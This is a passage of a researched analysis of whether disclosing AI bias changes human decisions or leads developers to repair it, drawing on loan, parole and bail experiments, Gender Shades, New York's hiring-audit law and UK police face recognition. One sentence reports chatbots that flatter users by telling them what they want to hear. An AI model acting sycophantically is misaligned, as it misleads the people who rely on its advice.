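| Explanations, compared with no explanations | Less equal | Less equal |
| Disclosure, without explanations | No significant change | No significant change |
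| Disclosure, added to explanations | No significant change | More equal |
| Both, compared with neither | No significant change | No significant change |

Explanations on their own made decisions less fair, even when people could see the bias. Participants who saw gender among the bars in the explanation were more likely to call the model unfair, but they accepted fewer women. Seeing reasons for a prediction may have made the prediction easier to believe.

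The disclosure helped only the people who also had explanations, and their ratio improved significantly only in the proxy condition. Where the model used gender directly, they accepted more women after the disclosure, but also slightly more men. People who received both the explanations and the disclosure did not differ significantly from people who received neither (last row). The simplest reading is that the disclosure undid damage that the explanations had done, which a lender could have avoided by not showing explanations.

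Part of the improvement might come from practice, since every group saw the disclosure between the two rounds. But practice probably doesn't explain all of it, because people who weren't shown explanations had just as much practice and didn't become significantly fairer.

After seeing the chart of colleges, people without explanations were significantly more likely to say that the model was unfair, but they didn't decide differently. Goyal and colleagues suggest that they lacked the information to overturn individual predictions, because they knew that the model was unfair to women as a group but not which women it had misjudged. Some had trouble remembering which colleges were which, and one participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

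Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point as fairness increased. That isn't surprising, because the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that the women had repaid late more often. An actual lender may or may not face the same trade-off, depending on whether the groups' records differ because of how people behave or because of how the data was collected.

### Showing the bias at the moment of decision

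In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) put a chart of the model's ethnic bias next to each piece of advice, whereas participants in the loan study had to remember a disclosure from several minutes earlier. The 48 participants, half of them Black and half White, decided whether to grant parole based on profiles adapted from the Broward County records. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with the advice and the chart.

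For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and White candidates, ignoring which was higher. They did the same for men and women. The average gaps were much smaller when people had the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that people made fairer decisions with the charts than they did unaided, and marginally fairer ones than they did with plain AI advice.

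However, the conditions differed in the number of decisions, which affects the size of the gap expected by chance. Even a completely unbiased participant who judges 60 percent of cases correctly, about the rate in all three conditions, can show a gap. With 8 decisions, there are 4 candidates of each race, so getting three right in one group and two in the other by luck produces a gap of 25 points. Such differences tend to even out over more decisions. The last row of the table gives the average gap that this unbiased participant would show.

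| Average gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI advice (16) | With advice and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and White candidates | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Between men and women | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Expected from luck alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those observed, and they would shrink at about the same rate. The same problem affects the study's most striking result, a fall in the racial gap in false positive rates from 40 points to 17. When participants decided alone, each one's rate for each race was based on only two people who had not reoffended. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of questions would not distort the results, but the arithmetic suggests that they did.

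The charts couldn't have helped people correct the advice anyway, because the researchers simulated both to keep control of the experiment. The advice was right exactly half the time for every group, and a random number generator produced the bias shown in the charts. A participant who saw a chart showing severe bias against Black candidates and adjusted for it would have been correcting a fault the advice didn't have. Putting the disclosure next to the decision is still a good idea, but this experiment provides almost no evidence for or against it.

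### General and specific warnings

Disclosure did not change the jurors' bail decisions or the decisions of the loan participants without explanations, even though both groups understood it. The jurors changed their estimates, and the loan participants recognised the unfairness.

The same thing has happened with other kinds of AI bias. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that tend to tell users what they want to hear. Labels that described this behavior and its effects changed what people thought of the chatbot, but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice about their relationships with other people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) found that people's opinions moved towards a writing assistant's slanted suggestions,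 whether or not the researchers had warned them about the slant. The comparison is loose, because neither experiment involved disparities between groups, and political questions don't have correct answers in the way that diagnostic questions do.

Research on sycophancy offers some explanations that could also apply here. People tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. A label may also give them a false sense that they understand the system, and earlier studies have linked that false sense to relying on the system more. A judge who has read the Wisconsin advisement many times could easily feel that the problem is under control.

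More specific information has worked better. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. Their 225 participants worked on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate with the AI's help by helping them notice its failures and leading them to rely on it more where it was better than they were.

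The second reason is that the graphical warnings in the bail experiment could only make participants more suspicious of the model, and people make new mistakes when they distrust a model that is often right. A description of which cases the model handles badly and which it handles well also gives people a reason to trust it in the cases it handles well.

A specific warning about race may help a judge less than the note about satellite images helped these participants, because someone who is told when not to rely on a model still needs something better to rely on. People can often check for themselves what is in a photograph, but they are much worse at predicting crime. In the experiment with 225 online workers, participants without a score were right 54 percent of the time, while COMPAS alone was right for 65 percent of defendants.

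Suppose a score is right for 68 percent of White defendants and 60 percent of Black defendants, and a judge working alone would be right for 54 percent of each. If the judge responds to an accurate warning about bias by ignoring the score for Black defendants, the judge will misjudge more of them, and the accuracy gap will grow from 8 points to 14. The judge could do better by adjusting the score, but that requires knowing the direction and size of the error, and the Wisconsin advisement doesn't give the size.

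A judge given a more specific advisement, such as that scores overstate Black defendants' risk by a certain amount, could use it only by reading the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. But defendants have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of race, according to one of the concurring opinions in *Loomis*. A radiologist who allows for a patient's dense breast tissue faces no such conflict.

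Developers may be able to describe the weak cases in other terms. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) presents a method that uses a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to group past cases by whether the main model got them right. A user looking at a new case then sees the model's accuracy on similar cases next to its overall accuracy of 80 percent. This differs from showing the model's confidence, which can be high even when a biased model is wrong. The user also does not have to remember which cases are risky. But the developer needs enough past cases of each type to measure the accuracy, and if the software can already identify the unreliable cases, a hospital might prefer deferral.

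### Judges at work

Most of this evidence comes from laypeople. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose them deliberately, because judges differ in their experience of machine advice and in the norms of their local courts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the advice. That is a reasonable way to study cause and effect, but an online worker's answer doesn't affect anyone's liberty. Participants also see a tidy summary of a case, whereas a judge has police reports, victims' statements, and a defendant in the room.

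Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed what happens when real judges receive risk scores. The best evidence is a 1,891-case randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use before trial. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them about 70 percent of the time, but they made about as many mistakes about who would reoffend as judges who did not see them. This held across race and sex.

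Judges can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it, so the 70 percent agreement rate may overstate how much they deferred to the tool. The lack of any effect on errors suggests that many of their decisions would have been the same without it. The judges certainly didn't follow the tool blindly, since they disagreed with it in 30 percent of cases, while Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10 percent. A study of sentencing in Virginia by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the influence of the recommendations declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little sign that judges rely too much on these tools.

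This result partly answers the fear that people will use biased models uncritically, at least in American courtrooms. It doesn't readily extend to hospitals, where clinicians may have less reason to resist advice and less time to form an independent view. The result also weakens the case for using a biased model with a warning. If judges mostly ignore a score, a warned judge with a biased score will decide much as a judge with no score would, so the tool has little benefit to offset its faults. The trial can't settle whether warnings work, because it varied whether judges saw the tool, not what they were told about its limits.

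Judges who depart from an algorithm's recommendations don't necessarily improve on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Victoria Angelova and colleagues' study of 62 bail judges, in which some judges did better than the algorithm by using information it lacked. These judges were significantly less likely to release defendants accused of violence against an adult. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will offend or miss a court date.

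In the Virginia study, judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. If a warning that a score may be unfair to minority offenders makes judges in a court like that rely on it less, as intended, it could leave Black defendants worse off.

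## Does disclosing a bias make an organisation more or less likely to fix it?

Even if judges and doctors take little notice of warnings, disclosure could protect people by changing what developers do. A company that has to publish an embarrassing error rate might hurry to lower it, or it might decide that disclosure is enough and move its engineers to other work.

Nobody seems to have compared developers who disclosed a disparity with developers who did not disclose a similar one. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments on people who give advice, a repeated audit of face-analysis software, and a New York City law on hiring tools.

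### Why a company might stop at disclosure

Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Developers who have disclosed a model's errors might feel entitled to leave them unfixed, because users have been told about them.

Disclosure can also pass responsibility to the user. If a hospital's doctors have read that a model misses deaths among Black women, the next missed death looks like a doctor's mistake. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) points out that the doctor may even be liable for it. The company's lawyers may see the disclosure as protection against a claim that the company hid the bias. And if the law requires only publication, the compliance department has finished its work once the document is online.

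Most of the experimental evidence concerns moral licensing and comes from research on conflicts of interest, in which an adviser profits from giving bad advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students play a game with six jars of coins, as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away and earned up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value.

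In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of those two groups learned this from a note in large bold type under the suggestion, while those in the other did not know. The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, which has the same title.

| Average per jar | Advisers paid for accuracy | Advisers paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Advisers paid for high guesses, disclosed |
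|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure barely changed the conflicted advisers' private estimates, but it roughly doubled the amount by which their advice exceeded those estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. The estimators discounted the advice more after reading the disclosure, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Their errors grew and they earned less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

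The coin jars, which held $18.16 on average, were an imperfect test. Students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed an estimator towards the right answer. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh from detailed property information. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to handwrite a disclosure.

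Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel justified in giving biased advice once they have warned the client, which is called moral licensing. Or they may exaggerate their advice because they expect the client to discount it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a later paper by the same researchers, examines both explanations. Only licensing seems likely to apply to AI developers, who would gain nothing by making a model worse for Black patients to offset doctors' distrust.

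Even then, the experiments are only an analogy. The advisers profited from the bias and could increase it by giving a higher number. Developers usually have no interest in the disparity itself and only want to avoid the cost of removing it, so licensing would lead them to neglect a repair rather than make the model worse. A repair also usually needs agreement from engineers, managers and lawyers, and a paragraph that one of them wrote in a model card may not make all of them feel licensed to neglect it.

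### When disclosure makes people behave better

The advisers in those experiments couldn't change how the researchers paid them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Their advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within ten.

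When the advisers had no choice about the conflict of interest, disclosure again made their advice less accurate. On average, their advice was 92 dots too high if they had to disclose the conflict and 29 too high if they didn't.

In the next experiment, 101 advisers could choose to receive either $5 if the other person guessed accurately or $10 if the other person guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the second option, which created a conflict of interest, but only 33 percent did so when they had to disclose the conflict. The average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of people who guessed accurately rose from 14 to 35 percent. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, the share who chose the conflict fell from 39 percent without disclosure to 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory,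 and to 24 percent when advisers could decide whether to disclose.

The benefit of disclosure came from advisers who gave up the conflict of interest so that they would have nothing embarrassing to reveal. They were willing to lose money to do this, at least in small amounts. In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it, and most who refused gave an ethical reason. Disclosure did not make the remaining conflicted advisers more honest, since in the third experiment they exaggerated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose.

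A disparity that a developer knows how to remove is a bit like a conflict of interest that an adviser can refuse. If the analogy holds, disclosure should encourage developers to fix the disparities they can, but have no effect, or a bad one, on the rest. That would be unfortunate, because people most often defend warnings as a response to disparities that nobody can yet fix. The analogy is weakest on what a fix requires, since refusing a conflict cost the advisers a dollar or two, whereas a developer may have to spend years collecting data from patients it has underrepresented.

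Some real markets have shown the same effect as the second and third experiments. Sah and Loewenstein cite carmakers that changed their designs after rollover ratings were published, and Los Angeles restaurants that became cleaner once they had to display hygiene grades. But diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, while patients and defendants usually can't choose another model, so any pressure on the developer has to come from hospitals and courts as customers, from rivals, or from the press.

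Other researchers are less optimistic. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar game a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This is a good objection to results that depend on clients recognizing bad advice, but it matters less for Sah and Loewenstein's, because their advisers changed their behavior before any client had to respond.

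### Naming companies in public

The best evidence about AI companies comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The photographs showed members of parliaments, with nearly equal numbers of men and women, and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

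In December 2017, the auditors sent the companies a version of the results that named none of them, and in February 2018 they published the names. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. In the table, the gap is the difference between a program's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

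| | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

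All three named companies had released new versions, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. IBM had updated results ready when Buolamwini presented the study in February, and the other two took about six months. Overall accuracy improved too, so the companies did not have to make their programs worse for anyone else. Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not named, had gaps in 2018 about as large as those the named companies had a year earlier.

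This doesn't prove that the audit caused the repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well, from a worse starting point. The named companies might have updated their programs anyway. The auditors also didn't assign companies to the two groups at random. They picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, and Amazon because it promoted face recognition to police. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably sped up the repairs, though five companies are too few to estimate by how much.

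*Gender Shades* also differed from ordinary disclosure because outsiders published the results. A company can't easily feel virtuous about admitting a fault that somebody else has exposed. The audit therefore shows that publicity can lead to repair, but it is weaker evidence of what a company will do after quietly describing the same fault in its own model card.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring tools. The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US anti-discrimination guidance. The city doesn't set a minimum ratio or tell employers how to fix a tool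 with a low one.

The law relies on publicity instead. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with bad results, and employers are supposed to respond by buying fairer tools. This can work only if job seekers can find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices meant to tell applicants about the tool.

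The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. In his dissertation, Cain warned of this kind of response, in which people rearrange their affairs to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure.

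Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. (Not all such software would fall under the law.)

The published results look fairly good at first. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53 percent of audits, but an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and their sample was larger and collected later. All the low ratios they found involved race, alone or combined with sex.

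However, the audits leave out many applicants. In 83 percent of them, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it did not know this for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could really be below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28 percent could be if they were spread across groups in the same way as the other applicants. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which mostly affects Indigenous applicants.

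Employers without enough real data can use test data, and the law barely specifies what kind. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores are likely to show little bias, however biased the tool is.

It is impossible to say whether publishing audits has led employers to repair their tools. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 audit reports from 2023 and found only 13. Even when they had both reports, they usually couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because of a new version of the tool or because different people had applied. Some employers had overwritten the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

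The law also made some employers wary of the tools, and they avoided them altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Withdrawal counts as a kind of repair, but these employers were avoiding a legal duty, and there is no sign that they had found a bias. The human recruiters who do the work instead may be more or less biased than the tools, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

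Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the department.

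The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become more aggressive overall. Another law firm's briefing, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a new commissioner with a larger budget and more staff. The city has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

More enforcement would probably mean more published audits, but an employer can fully comply with Local Law 144 while posting a very poor impact ratio every year. DLA Piper advises employers to list their tools, get valid audits, check their notices and keep records. None of these steps involves repairing a biased tool. A briefing on discrimination law would presumably cover repairs in more detail, but the omission shows how easily an employer's compliance work can stop once the audit is published.

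### Safer not to know

An employer that suspects its hiring tool is biased may be better off not testing it. If it doesn't publish an audit, the city can fine it up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. But if it publishes a low impact ratio, rejected applicants and federal regulators can use that as evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues note that such a case can cost far more than the fines. No federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish honestly.

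Suppose that publishing a bad ratio would add $200,000 to an employer's expected legal costs. If the city has a 5 percent chance of catching a silent employer and imposing the full fine for a year, silence costs about $27,000 on average. The chance would have to rise above 36 percent before publishing became cheaper. These numbers are invented, but a department that finds one problem in 32 audits gives employers little reason to fear a fine.

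Some evidence suggests that employers reason this way. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with only nine low ratios out of 386. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

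A penalty that applies only to biases an employer knows about may leave more biases unfixed, because it gives employers a reason not to look for them. An employer that hides an audit can still fix the problem quietly, but one that never commissions an audit doesn't know what to fix. A penalty for the disparity itself, whether or not the employer had measured it, would not discourage audits in this way. Lawmakers could also protect employers who publish a bad result and then act on it, although that protection would have to expire if the bias was never fixed.

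### How much developers disclose

Developers of medical products and general AI models don't disclose much about bias either. Fehr and colleagues looked for public information about 14 AI radiology products on sale in Europe in January 2023. Regulators had classed all of them as devices that can contribute to serious harm. The researchers scored each product on 55 questions, giving a full point for a complete answer and half a point for a partial one.

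The median product earned 29.1 percent of the available points, and scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 percent. Ten products had published performance results, but only five had anything on fairness between demographic groups. Four had information about which groups the product was or wasn't suitable for. No vendor described how it monitored its product for bias after release.

These scores may be slightly too low because Fehr and colleagues spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website and did not count articles behind paywalls. Hospitals may also receive documents that the public doesn't. But a patient who wanted to know whether a product worked for people like them would usually have found nothing.

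Model cards have similar gaps. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually described how they had trained the model, but often left out its limitations and how they had evaluated it. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models, downloads rose moderately. Users may therefore reward documentation, but not necessarily a smaller disparity. The gaps reported in *Evaluation Cards* suggest that documentation was still incomplete in 2026.

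Governments don't always know which AI tools they use. New York City relies on its agencies to report theirs, according to City & State (2026), a news outlet that covers New York politics.

This weakens one version of the worry that disclosure will replace repair. Most of these developers can't be using disclosure as an excuse not to fix bias, because they haven't disclosed anything about it. They are more likely to leave a disparity both unrepaired and unmentioned. A disclosure that leads to no repair at least gives hospitals and journalists information they can use.

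### When publication has led to repair

*Gender Shades* tested three competing products on the same photographs and reported the results together, so customers could easily see which was worst. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, New York employers each publish their own audit on their own website, using data that may come from other employers. An applicant who found two of these audits would have trouble comparing them.

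The companies in *Gender Shades* could also retrain their own programs, but most employers in New York lease their hiring tools from vendors, who train and maintain the models. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over vendors based elsewhere, so the organisation that has to publish a bad result usually can't fix the tool. It can complain to the vendor or switch to another. That might be enough if many employers did it, but they would need comparable audits to choose a new vendor.

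It also helps if someone independent checks the repair. IBM reported that its new program made mistakes on 3.5 percent of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the cases in which the program was at least 99 percent confident. The improvement was real, but without the repeat audit it would have looked much more complete than it was.

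The biases reported in *Gender Shades* were also relatively easy to fix. The companies suggested that they had mainly needed more varied training data, and large technology companies can usually get photographs of faces, though not always properly. IBM built a more diverse dataset from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. A hospital that needs records from more Black women in intensive care can't get them as easily, and publicity alone won't supply them.

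Finally, companies tend to fix what the auditors measured. *Gender Shades* covered only programs that guess a person's sex. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White faces, and African American women often had the highest rate.

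## What happened when tools known to be biased stayed in use with warnings?

British police use face-recognition software to look for suspects, and it has the same kind of fault as many of the algorithms in the 2019 US tests. It returns more false matches for Black and Asian people than for White people, and the most for Black women. Police chiefs have known this since September 2024. They ordered a fix, reversed it a month later, and kept using the software on the basis that officers would catch its mistakes.

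Police start a search with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera. Software from the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. It scores each image for similarity and can return the closest ones above a threshold. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, bought the software for police forces. According to its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

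### What the software gets wrong

The fullest figures come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a study for the Home Office by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets to search a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody images. In 3,513 searches, the database held another picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false positive.

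| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

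The laboratory's main results are for the 0.8 setting. At that setting, the rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent, so nearly all of the difference between Black and White people came from women.

In this table, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the ratio of Black to White false positives from about 4 to well over 100, but shrinks the gap from 39 percentage points to 5. A critic of the software could cite the ratio, while a defender could cite the gap, since the higher threshold exposes far fewer people to the bias. At 0.9 there are no false positives, but the software misses 13 percent of the Black people who are in the database, compared with 9 percent of the White people and 2 percent of the Asian people.

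The police and the Home Office have refused to say which threshold they use, but the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99 percent of searches. This suggests a threshold of 0.8 or lower. In the laboratory's test, the software barely exceeded 99 percent at 0.8 and exceeded it by more at lower thresholds, where the false positive rates are much higher. Rates in real use could differ, because the real database is about 100 times larger and many of the pictures are poor.

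A false match doesn't harm the person in the picture from the crime scene. It harms somebody whose custody image looks similar and who may become a suspect, usually a person of the same race and sex. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would come up wrongly if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women accounted for about 1 percent of arrests but 9 percent of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.7, while White men accounted for 69 percent of arrests and 29 percent of false top matches. (The test database held equal numbers from each group, which the real one surely does not.)

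### A repair that lasted a month

Signs of the problem appeared before 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe Home Office tests in 2022, a year after an upgrade. The new version found seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but it produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied by race. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's study in winter 2023, alongside work to significantly increase the number of searches. The department received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026).

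Police chiefs learned of the bias in September, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for a match. According to council documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was producing results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

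The complaint is serious. At 25,000 searches a month, roughly 10,500 that used to give a detective someone to investigate would have returned nobody. If one in ten of those had led to the right person, police would have lost about 1,000 correct identifications a month, some of them for rapes and murders. If one in a hundred had, they would have lost about 100. The decision should have depended heavily on that proportion, but neither the police nor the Home Office has published it.

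A possible match can be of little use. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98 percent of searches in Scotland produced no match or lead. Other forces may do better, and many searches fail because the person isn't in the database. But if a similar figure applied across Britain, most of the possible matches the police wanted back showed the wrong person.

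In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false positives for Black women from 9.9 to 1.2 percent and lost fewer than two correct matches in a hundred. But the laboratory's photographs were generally sharp and well posed. A blurred still from a security camera will tend to score lower even against the right person, which probably explains part of the much larger fall in matches in practice.

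The police could fairly say that witnesses and officers' memories also lead to the wrong people, and that nobody has shown that detectives would be less biased without the software. This is a reason to keep face searches, but a weaker reason to reject the higher threshold, which would have left the police with the same software and a shorter list of suspects.

For more than a year, hardly anybody outside the police and the Home Office knew about the bias. Ministers learned of it in October 2024. In spring 2025 the police inspectorate, which may not have known, urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only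 in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", since the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office published the test results on 4 December 2025. They were part of an announcement about expanding the use of facial recognition (Biometric Update, *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*).

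### Why the police carried on

The Home Office's first argument was public protection. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the "gamechanging technology" would help the police put "criminals and rapists behind bars".

The main defence against the charge of bias was human review. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, and an investigating officer then checks the match and looks for other evidence. Officers may not act on the software's result alone. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind people of these steps, and updated the assessments they make under their legal duty to consider equality. The Home Office said the police were confident that their training and procedures "protect the public from the identified bias".

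But the rules had required all of this from the start. The Home Office itself says the safeguards "have always been in place", so the reissued guidance was little more than a warning to officers to follow their existing instructions. Nobody had measured how well they followed them. The laboratory tested only the software and expressly excluded any correction by its users. Their job is difficult because the software shows them the faces, out of millions, that look most like the suspect.

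As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although it isn't known how many people they had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case. It said this was "more by luck than design", according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

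The last part of the defence was that the problem was temporary, because the Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm.

### What the inspectors found

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to assess how effective the safeguards were, according to the department's statement in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Jones told Parliament that the inspectors would also look at whether the bias had affected anyone.

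Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' November 2026 finding that some investigators "didn't know" that search results were "intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, which makes a reliable match less likely. The inspectors confirmed that the software was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

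Eleven months earlier, the Home Office had said that officers always looked for corroboration, but some officers evidently did not know they had to. The message seems not to have reached everyone who needed it, whereas people in the experiments generally understood the warnings and then decided much as before.

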